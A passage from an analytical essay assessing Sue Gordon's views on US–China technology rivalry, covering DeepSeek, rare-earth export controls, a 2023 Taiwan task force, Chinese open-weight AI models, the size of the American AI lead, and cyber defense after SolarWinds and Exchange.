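But DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips designed to comply with an earlier version of the export controls, used methods that American researchers would recognize, and published much of what it did, so it was not working in a separate Chinese technological world. The essay lists other signs that anyone looking could have found. Chinese media had profiled the company in 2023, SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and its home city of Hangzhou was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year, about $34 million, toward computing costs. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the fall of 2024.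 If a company this open surprised the United States, it was more because too few officials were paying attention than because Chinese technology had become hard to understand.

The episode therefore supports Gordon's recommendation better than her account of the problem. She wanted more investment in understanding China's capabilities, and the essay also recommends more intelligence work on foreign technology, along with fewer bureaucratic hurdles for analysts who want to talk to American companies. The essay acknowledges that it can't show what the agencies knew in secret. The later American accusation that DeepSeek had copied from American models also makes the episode harder to interpret, though Gordon had described such a mixture of borrowed knowledge and domestic effort in 2020.

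### Rare earths

The Cipher Brief also asked Gordon what would happen if China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and many other products. She said controls "would have impact" and should push the United States to invest in production at home or in Africa. She added that China would suffer too, which would create an opening for other suppliers, and that working with allies would give some protection. Lewis was less concerned, saying rare earths were "not a choke point" because many countries have them. He said China dominated the market because others did not want the pollution, and that new companies would enter if China cut off exports.

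In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. In October, China announced much broader rules that would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump met Xi at the end of the month, China suspended those rules for a year, and the United States lowered a tariff and suspended a new export rule of its own.

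Gordon's answer holds up better. Lewis was right that the metals are not especially rare, but car factories can't use the ore until someone refines it, and new refineries take years to build. In 2023 China had 60 percent of rare earth mining but 85 percent of processing. The market also did not respond on its own. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a large stake in MP Materials, the main American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Gordon's point about the cost to China has held up less well so far, since Beijing gained concessions from Washington before other suppliers could take much of its business. China may still lose customers in the long run because of the controls.

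### The 2023 task force

In June 2023 the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, published a consensus report by a 17-member task force on Taiwan. Gordon chaired the task force with Michael Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. David Sacks, a researcher at the Council, wrote the text. The members endorse the report's general thrust "though not necessarily every finding and recommendation", so any given sentence may not reflect Gordon's own opinion.

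In the task force's report, *U.S.-Taiwan Relations in a New Era*, Gordon, Mullen and Sacks partly accepted the "silicon shield" theory, which holds that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips. China imported $415 billion of semiconductors in 2022, more than it spent on imported oil, and they judged that Taiwan's role in supply chains "acts as a brake to hostilities". But they thought a Chinese leader who saw the chance of peaceful unification being lost for good, and who expected to win, would probably attack whatever the economic cost.

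They also rejected the opposite theory, that China might invade to seize the factories. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, and it could not run the fabs if it took them. The engineers would probably flee or refuse to work, and the machines need parts and support from the United States and its allies. This argument seems stronger than the one about the limits of the silicon shield, because it rests on how fabs operate rather than on guesses about what Xi would sacrifice.

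The task force was gloomier about American dependence than Gordon had been in 2020. Even if the new factories succeeded, it said, the United States would not become self-sufficient "for decades". TSMC intended to keep its research in Taiwan, where hundreds of suppliers are a short drive from its plants, and the Arizona fabs would need engineers flying back and forth. Sarah Sewall of In-Q-Tel had made a similar point in 2020, telling The Cipher Brief that the country could not practically hope to make all its chips at home. Gordon's earlier forecast of a Taiwan that is "not critical" did not require full self-sufficiency, but it is hard to reconcile with decades of heavy reliance.

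The economic recommendations followed from this. The task force wanted enough American capacity to make advanced chips for defense, data centers and other vital uses, along with immigration reform to attract engineers. It thought bringing back most chipmaking was unrealistic, and warned that pushing too hard for it could weaken Taiwan and help China. It also proposed:

- a full trade agreement with Taiwan;
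- less reliance on China in a wide range of industries;
- sanctions prepared with allies in advance and shown to Beijing;
- a group of Indo-Pacific countries that would answer Chinese trade bans together and compensate the victims.

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal that mainly exchanged lower American tariffs for Taiwanese investment in the United States. It emphasized moving factories more than the task force had advised.

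Seven members added separate views, and none of them disputed the findings on chips. They disagreed mostly over how to deter China. Paul Heer, a former intelligence officer, thought the text overemphasized military deterrence and underestimated how far Beijing was reacting to American and Taiwanese moves. Margaret Lewis, a law professor, was also uncomfortable with the military emphasis. Daniel Russel and Douglas Paal wanted more effort to convince Beijing that peaceful unification remained possible, and more urgent preparation for a blockade. Ivan Kanapathy and Matthew Pottinger, who both worked in Trump's first White House, thought reassurance would only invite aggression. The objection most related to the economic findings came from Patricia Kim of the Brookings Institution, who thought the text took too little account of the harm China would suffer if it attacked, including isolation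 from the advanced economies. If she is right, economic harm is a stronger deterrent than her colleagues believed.

### What she said for herself

When the task force published its findings, Gordon discussed them on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Future of U.S.-Taiwan Relations*, released on 20 June 2023. She suggested judging China's intentions by its interests. She put nationalism first and economics second, and said of Taiwan's semiconductors that the Chinese "can't lose that". Her view is compatible with the task force's, though she gave the chips a little more weight among China's motives than the task force did.

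At the launch event, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Relations in a New Era*, she said Taiwan matters to the United States for reasons including security, alliances, world order and democracy. She said the economic reason was "not just the proximate cause of the chips" but also what it would mean for such a vibrant economy to stop working. Mullen said at the same event that Taiwan makes 60 to 70 percent of the world's semiconductors. That figure fits Taiwan's 68 percent share of the foundry market in 2021. Its share of all chips is much smaller, because companies like Intel and Samsung make their own.

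She was blunter at a Washington Post forum that summer. According to International Business Times' *US-China War Is 'So Bad'*, she called a Chinese invasion "a sure thing" and said a war would make the pandemic's impact "seem like a speed bump". The first remark contradicts the task force, which had said war was not inevitable. However, this second-hand account quotes only three words of that remark and may have left out a qualification.

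### Do the chips justify defending Taiwan?

Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, argues that semiconductors are no reason to defend Taiwan. The practical case for this is good, because a war would probably halt the factories even if the United States won. They depend on imported materials, steady power and open shipping lanes. The task force cited an estimate that a blockade alone would cost the world economy $2.5 trillion a year. Sending troops to protect the chip supply could therefore destroy it, and building factories elsewhere would be safer.

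The objection is strongest against people who argue mainly from chips, and Gordon's "not just" suggests she isn't one of them. She would presumably also answer that the aim is to prevent a war rather than to win one. But deterrence works only if Beijing believes the United States might fight, so the losses from fighting still matter.

Gordon said in 2020 that the situation would "change for the positive" if the United States rebuilt its manufacturing. It would for the United States, but Taiwan might lose some of its claim on American protection. In January 2026 the columnist Jim Geraghty raised this worry in The Washington Post, asking whether Trump might abandon the island. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) replied that his idea of Taiwan's security was outdated and that he had misread TSMC's role. The question is partly hypothetical for now, since the United States still needs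 TSMC's plants in Taiwan for its newest chips and for much of its advanced packaging.

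## What does she want the United States and its allies to do?

Gordon gave much of her advice on 16 March 2021, in an online panel on national technology strategy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS had argued that China approached new technology as a nation while American efforts were disjointed, according to Nextgov's *Experts Explore the Need for a National Technology Strategy*. Gordon wanted the US government to choose a goal before choosing technologies, fund long-term research, do more to defend companies from foreign hackers, and tell allies its plans sooner.

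### Choosing a goal first

In CNAS's *Transcript from Crafting a U.S. National Technology Strategy* (2021), Gordon said information mattered most for American competitiveness in the long run, because most opportunities and threats now pass through it. She said computing, AI and microprocessors help a country use information faster than its rivals can, while other technologies protect that information. She wanted the government to decide first what it wants to be able to do with information and then develop whatever that takes, rather than start by setting a target for each technology.

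Her model was President Kennedy's promise to land a man on the Moon. Nobody knew how to do it, but once he had set the goal, engineers could work out what they needed. "We did not get to the moon by developing Tang and Velcro," she said. (Both products are older than the Moon program, which only made them famous. Integrated circuits would be a better example, since the program bought a large share of the early ones.)

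The comparison is imperfect because everyone could tell when Kennedy's goal had been met, while "advantage with information" has no clear end point and Gordon didn't name a more specific target. Another panelist, the former Pentagon official Loren Schulman, pointed out that a list of the top five technologies might hold for six months and then change drastically. That favors Gordon's approach, because a goal can outlast any list, but someone still has to translate the goal into budgets.

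In an interview with The Cipher Brief (2023) about the new National Intelligence Strategy, which sets priorities for the intelligence agencies, she said the United States had tried to protect technology by listing items, mostly drawn from government programs, that companies can't export. She hoped the agencies would now help to spot important technologies wherever they came from. She also called the strategy "a little light" on how to reach its goals, which is equally true of her own 2021 remarks.

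### Do open societies have an advantage?

Gordon told the CNAS panel that "free and open societies disproportionately want to have assurance of information". Information assurance means confidence that data are intact, systems can be trusted and algorithms do what they are meant to do. She thought this gave the United States an advantage, though she didn't say why. Presumably customers who demand trustworthy systems give companies a reason to build them, and a Chinese company can't credibly promise to keep data from a government that can force it to hand the data over. However, customers who want assurance may not be willing to pay for it.

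Chinese open-weight AI models are a test of Gordon's advice, though she did not make the comparison herself, having spoken 20 months before ChatGPT appeared. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint investigation of American companies that use them. The companies liked the low price, the freedom to customize, and performance close to that of the best American models. The two Republican chairmen saw a repeat of what had happened with Huawei. Small carriers kept buying its equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it.

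One of the companies, Airbnb, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

This seems to count against Gordon, since companies in an open society chose the cheaper product. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, as saying that companies will "as always" put a lower initial cost ahead of security. But Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, so its customers' data need not pass through China, and nobody in Beijing can switch off a model it has already downloaded. In these respects Airbnb has more control than a carrier with Huawei towers.

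It is harder to check that the model does what it is meant to do. The committees found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Gordon said open societies want their algorithms "to be provable", but nobody can yet prove what a large AI model will do, even if it was developed in the United States.

Price matters too. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the worry that companies must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A company might care about assurance and still decide that the American product costs too much. So the episode shows that the preference Gordon attributes to open societies is not yet much of a competitive advantage, but it doesn't refute her claim that they have it.

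### How large is the American lead in AI?

The United States still leads in at least one technology for using information, AI. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead largely to chips. China makes only about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, he said, though smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technology competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

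Other measures differ. Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying through distillation could widen the gap to nine months. These findings are compatible, since a small difference in scores can take months to close. The United States also has far more computing power. It has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

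The House chairmen wrote that people could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cited a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a five-month lag, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer one for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. But the chairmen were right to doubt the word "safely", because hackers anywhere can download Zhipu's model, and barring American companies from using it would not stop them.

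Gordon's two groups of technologies also affect each other. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* that part of Chinese models' ability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If so, an American company that protects its models badly also shortens the American lead in using them.

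### Incentives and patient money

An audience member asked the 2021 panel whether Congress would tolerate the risks that innovation requires. Gordon said lawmakers tend to prevent bad things rather than allow good ones. She accepted regulation but wanted at least as much effort put into incentives.

Congress is now considering both bans and incentives for AI. The House committees would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want an American open-weight program. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Gordon's preference makes sense here because a ban alone would leave companies with the expensive models they were trying to avoid. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight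 Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warns that America, having bet on the most advanced models, could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. But incentives could be costly. The committees found that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support, so an American program might have to subsidize its models for years to match their prices.

In her closing remarks, Gordon asked for long-term investment in research and education. She said the government was "really good at" long time horizons, patience and deep pockets. But earlier in the event, Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, had said that officials change jobs every two or three years, and that this was why the Navy kept Admiral Hyman Rickover in charge of its nuclear program for so long.

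The record since then is closer to Flournoy's description. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized a 2024 budget of $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, but Congress provided about $9 billion. President Trump then proposed to cut the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but a laboratory planning ten years of work could not have counted on that.

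Gordon was more critical of how the government buys technology. In 2023 she told The Cipher Brief that companies can't decide where to invest until officials make clear what capabilities they need and commit money to them. Small grants can do harm, because a startup may spend its own money hoping for a contract that never comes. The Defense Innovation Board, on which she served, had just published a study of the problem, and she was astounded that people were still discussing it 25 years after she designed In-Q-Tel.

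Gordon thought officials with enough "clarity and vision" could overcome all the obstacles in the purchasing system. This is probably too optimistic. Flournoy wanted to retrain purchasing officials and promote them for taking sensible risks, since the present system rewards caution. Reform is more urgent now because an agency that takes more than six months to buy an AI model may get one no better than those Chinese developers already offer.

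### Who should defend companies against states?

The panel met soon after two very large break-ins. In the first, Russian hackers got into the system that SolarWinds, a Texas company, used to build its network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed an update the hackers had tampered with. The hackers then chose about 100 companies and nine federal agencies to spy on. FireEye, a security company that was also hacked, uncovered the operation after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

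Microsoft disclosed the other break-in on 2 March 2021. Chinese hackers had found unknown flaws in Exchange, its email software, which many organizations run on their own servers. They used the flaws to steal email and install hidden programs that would let them return. Other groups soon began using the same flaws, and there were tens of thousands of victims.

Gordon concluded from these cases that attacks were cheap and would get worse, and that the people who saw them first and had to decide what to do increasingly worked outside government. In her view, those people needed incentives to share what they knew. (A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share such information, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the fall of 2025.) She also wanted the government to help more, saying it was "absolutely unfair" to blame a company after a foreign state had attacked it.

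A month later the FBI showed what more help could involve. With a court's permission, it deleted the hackers' programs from hundreds of private Exchange servers in the United States without asking the owners first. This protected organizations that had failed to protect themselves, but some owners might reasonably dislike government agents altering their computers.

Gordon said companies should still take basic precautions, which she compared to locking the front door. These included installing security updates, knowing what is happening on their networks and sharing information. She also called cybersecurity a leadership issue rather than a technical one. Updates protected Exchange users once Microsoft had released them. In the SolarWinds attack, however, customers who updated promptly let the hackers in, and FireEye exposed the hackers by paying attention to its own network.

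Her point about fairness is most convincing for those customers, who had little chance of detecting a tampered update from a company they trusted. It is less convincing for SolarWinds, which was a victim but had also sold the product that exposed them. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, alleging that it had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let a claim about the company's earlier security statement proceed, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025. The judge's approach suggests a sensible rule of holding companies responsible for what they promised, not simply for having been hacked.

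Others wanted software makers to take more responsibility. CNAS's *The Cyber Social Contract* (2022) argued that responsibility for these risks was poorly distributed, citing the 2021 attack on the largest American fuel pipeline, in which a single stolen password probably led to gasoline shortages along the East Coast. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for carelessly made products. Gordon could accept that and still defend the victims of foreign states, but on the panel she did not distinguish careless companies from victims. Microsoft, for which she has done consulting work, has been both. In 2024 a federal review board concluded that a later Chinese break-in to its email service had been preventable.

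### The *Foreign Affairs* essay

In *America's Cyber-Reckoning*, Gordon and Eric Rosenbach (2022), a former Pentagon chief of staff, called American cyber strategy a failing one. They recalled that a decade earlier officials had feared a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" that would kill people and destroy infrastructure. It never came, and Gordon and Rosenbach thought ordinary deterrence would stop an adversary who wanted to try. But deterrence had evidently not prevented the SolarWinds or Exchange break-ins, in which the hackers took information and left the machinery intact. The essay favored a stronger CISA, the federal agency that helps companies and local governments defend their networks.

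A year earlier, Knake (2021) had drawn a different conclusion from SolarWinds in *The U.S. Failed to Execute Its Cyberstrategy—and Russia Pounced*. He thought the existing strategy was good enough but that the government lacked the discipline and resources to carry it out. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a stronger CISA would also help carry out the strategy Knake defended. But he also wanted a response to Russia that would deter further attacks, which is harder to justify if SolarWinds was ordinary espionage, as Defense Priorities describes it.

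The discovery of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that prepared for sabotage, makes the essay's confidence in deterrence look a little less justified. The hackers have not caused the destruction officials once feared, so deterrence may be working in peacetime, but they seem to want the option of sabotage in a war.

Washington has since moved away from the essay's advice on CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Ferren's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* describes the administration's strategy as centered on hacking back at America's attackers. A more sympathetic assessment in War on the Rocks praises the strategy's emphasis on recovering quickly from attacks, but finds that other administration decisions threaten to undermine it.

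### Telling allies earlier

Gordon wanted the United States to involve its allies before it settled its policy. She told the 2021 panel that allies would be "delighted to know where we think we're going". She cited Huawei, where partners had already made their decisions and found it hard to catch up. She also wanted the United States to say which technologies it considered important and which uses most needed protection.

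Earlier notice would have saved carriers some of the cost of replacing equipment, but it would not have made Huawei's competitors cheaper. Schulman added that some American decisions would hurt allied industries no matter how early Washington announced them, and that Washington should admit this from the start. She also noted that allies often don't know which American agency to talk to about technology.

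Gordon next suggested that the allies agree on what they wanted to achieve or preserve and let each country choose its own methods. She mentioned data and privacy, where national laws differ a good deal. The 5G dispute shows the limits of this approach. A conference of about 30 countries in Prague produced nonbinding security principles in May 2019, but the participants still treated Huawei very differently afterward.

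American controls on chipmaking machines are a counterexample. Washington imposed them in October 2022, before it had an agreement with the Netherlands or Japan, which make many of the machines. Both countries adopted their own restrictions the next year after American pressure. But Washington needed the cooperation of only two governments, and it had considerable leverage over them. Gordon's patience seems more useful for persuading dozens of countries to pay more for phone networks.

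AI may turn out more like the phone networks. Bajraktari wants the United States and its allies to build "some kind of a common technology stack", meaning shared chips, software and models. That goes beyond agreeing on principles. Allied companies would also have the same reasons as Airbnb to prefer a free Chinese model.

Finally, Gordon wanted to build on the existing ties between national security agencies, which had survived many disagreements over policy. In 2023 she praised the new intelligence strategy for looking beyond the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some cooperation on AI already follows this pattern. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, reports a joint test by American and British government institutes of how well a Chinese model, Kimi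 K3, could carry out cyberattacks. Allies that have helped to test a model have their own evidence, so they don't need to rely on an American warning the way many did with Huawei.

These ties depend on allies trusting Washington, and Gordon no longer seems to take that trust for granted. In 2026 she complained that Trump's words made allies feel the United States had changed sides. Most of her appearances since 2024 listed by NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, are about Trump or the state of the intelligence agencies rather than technology.
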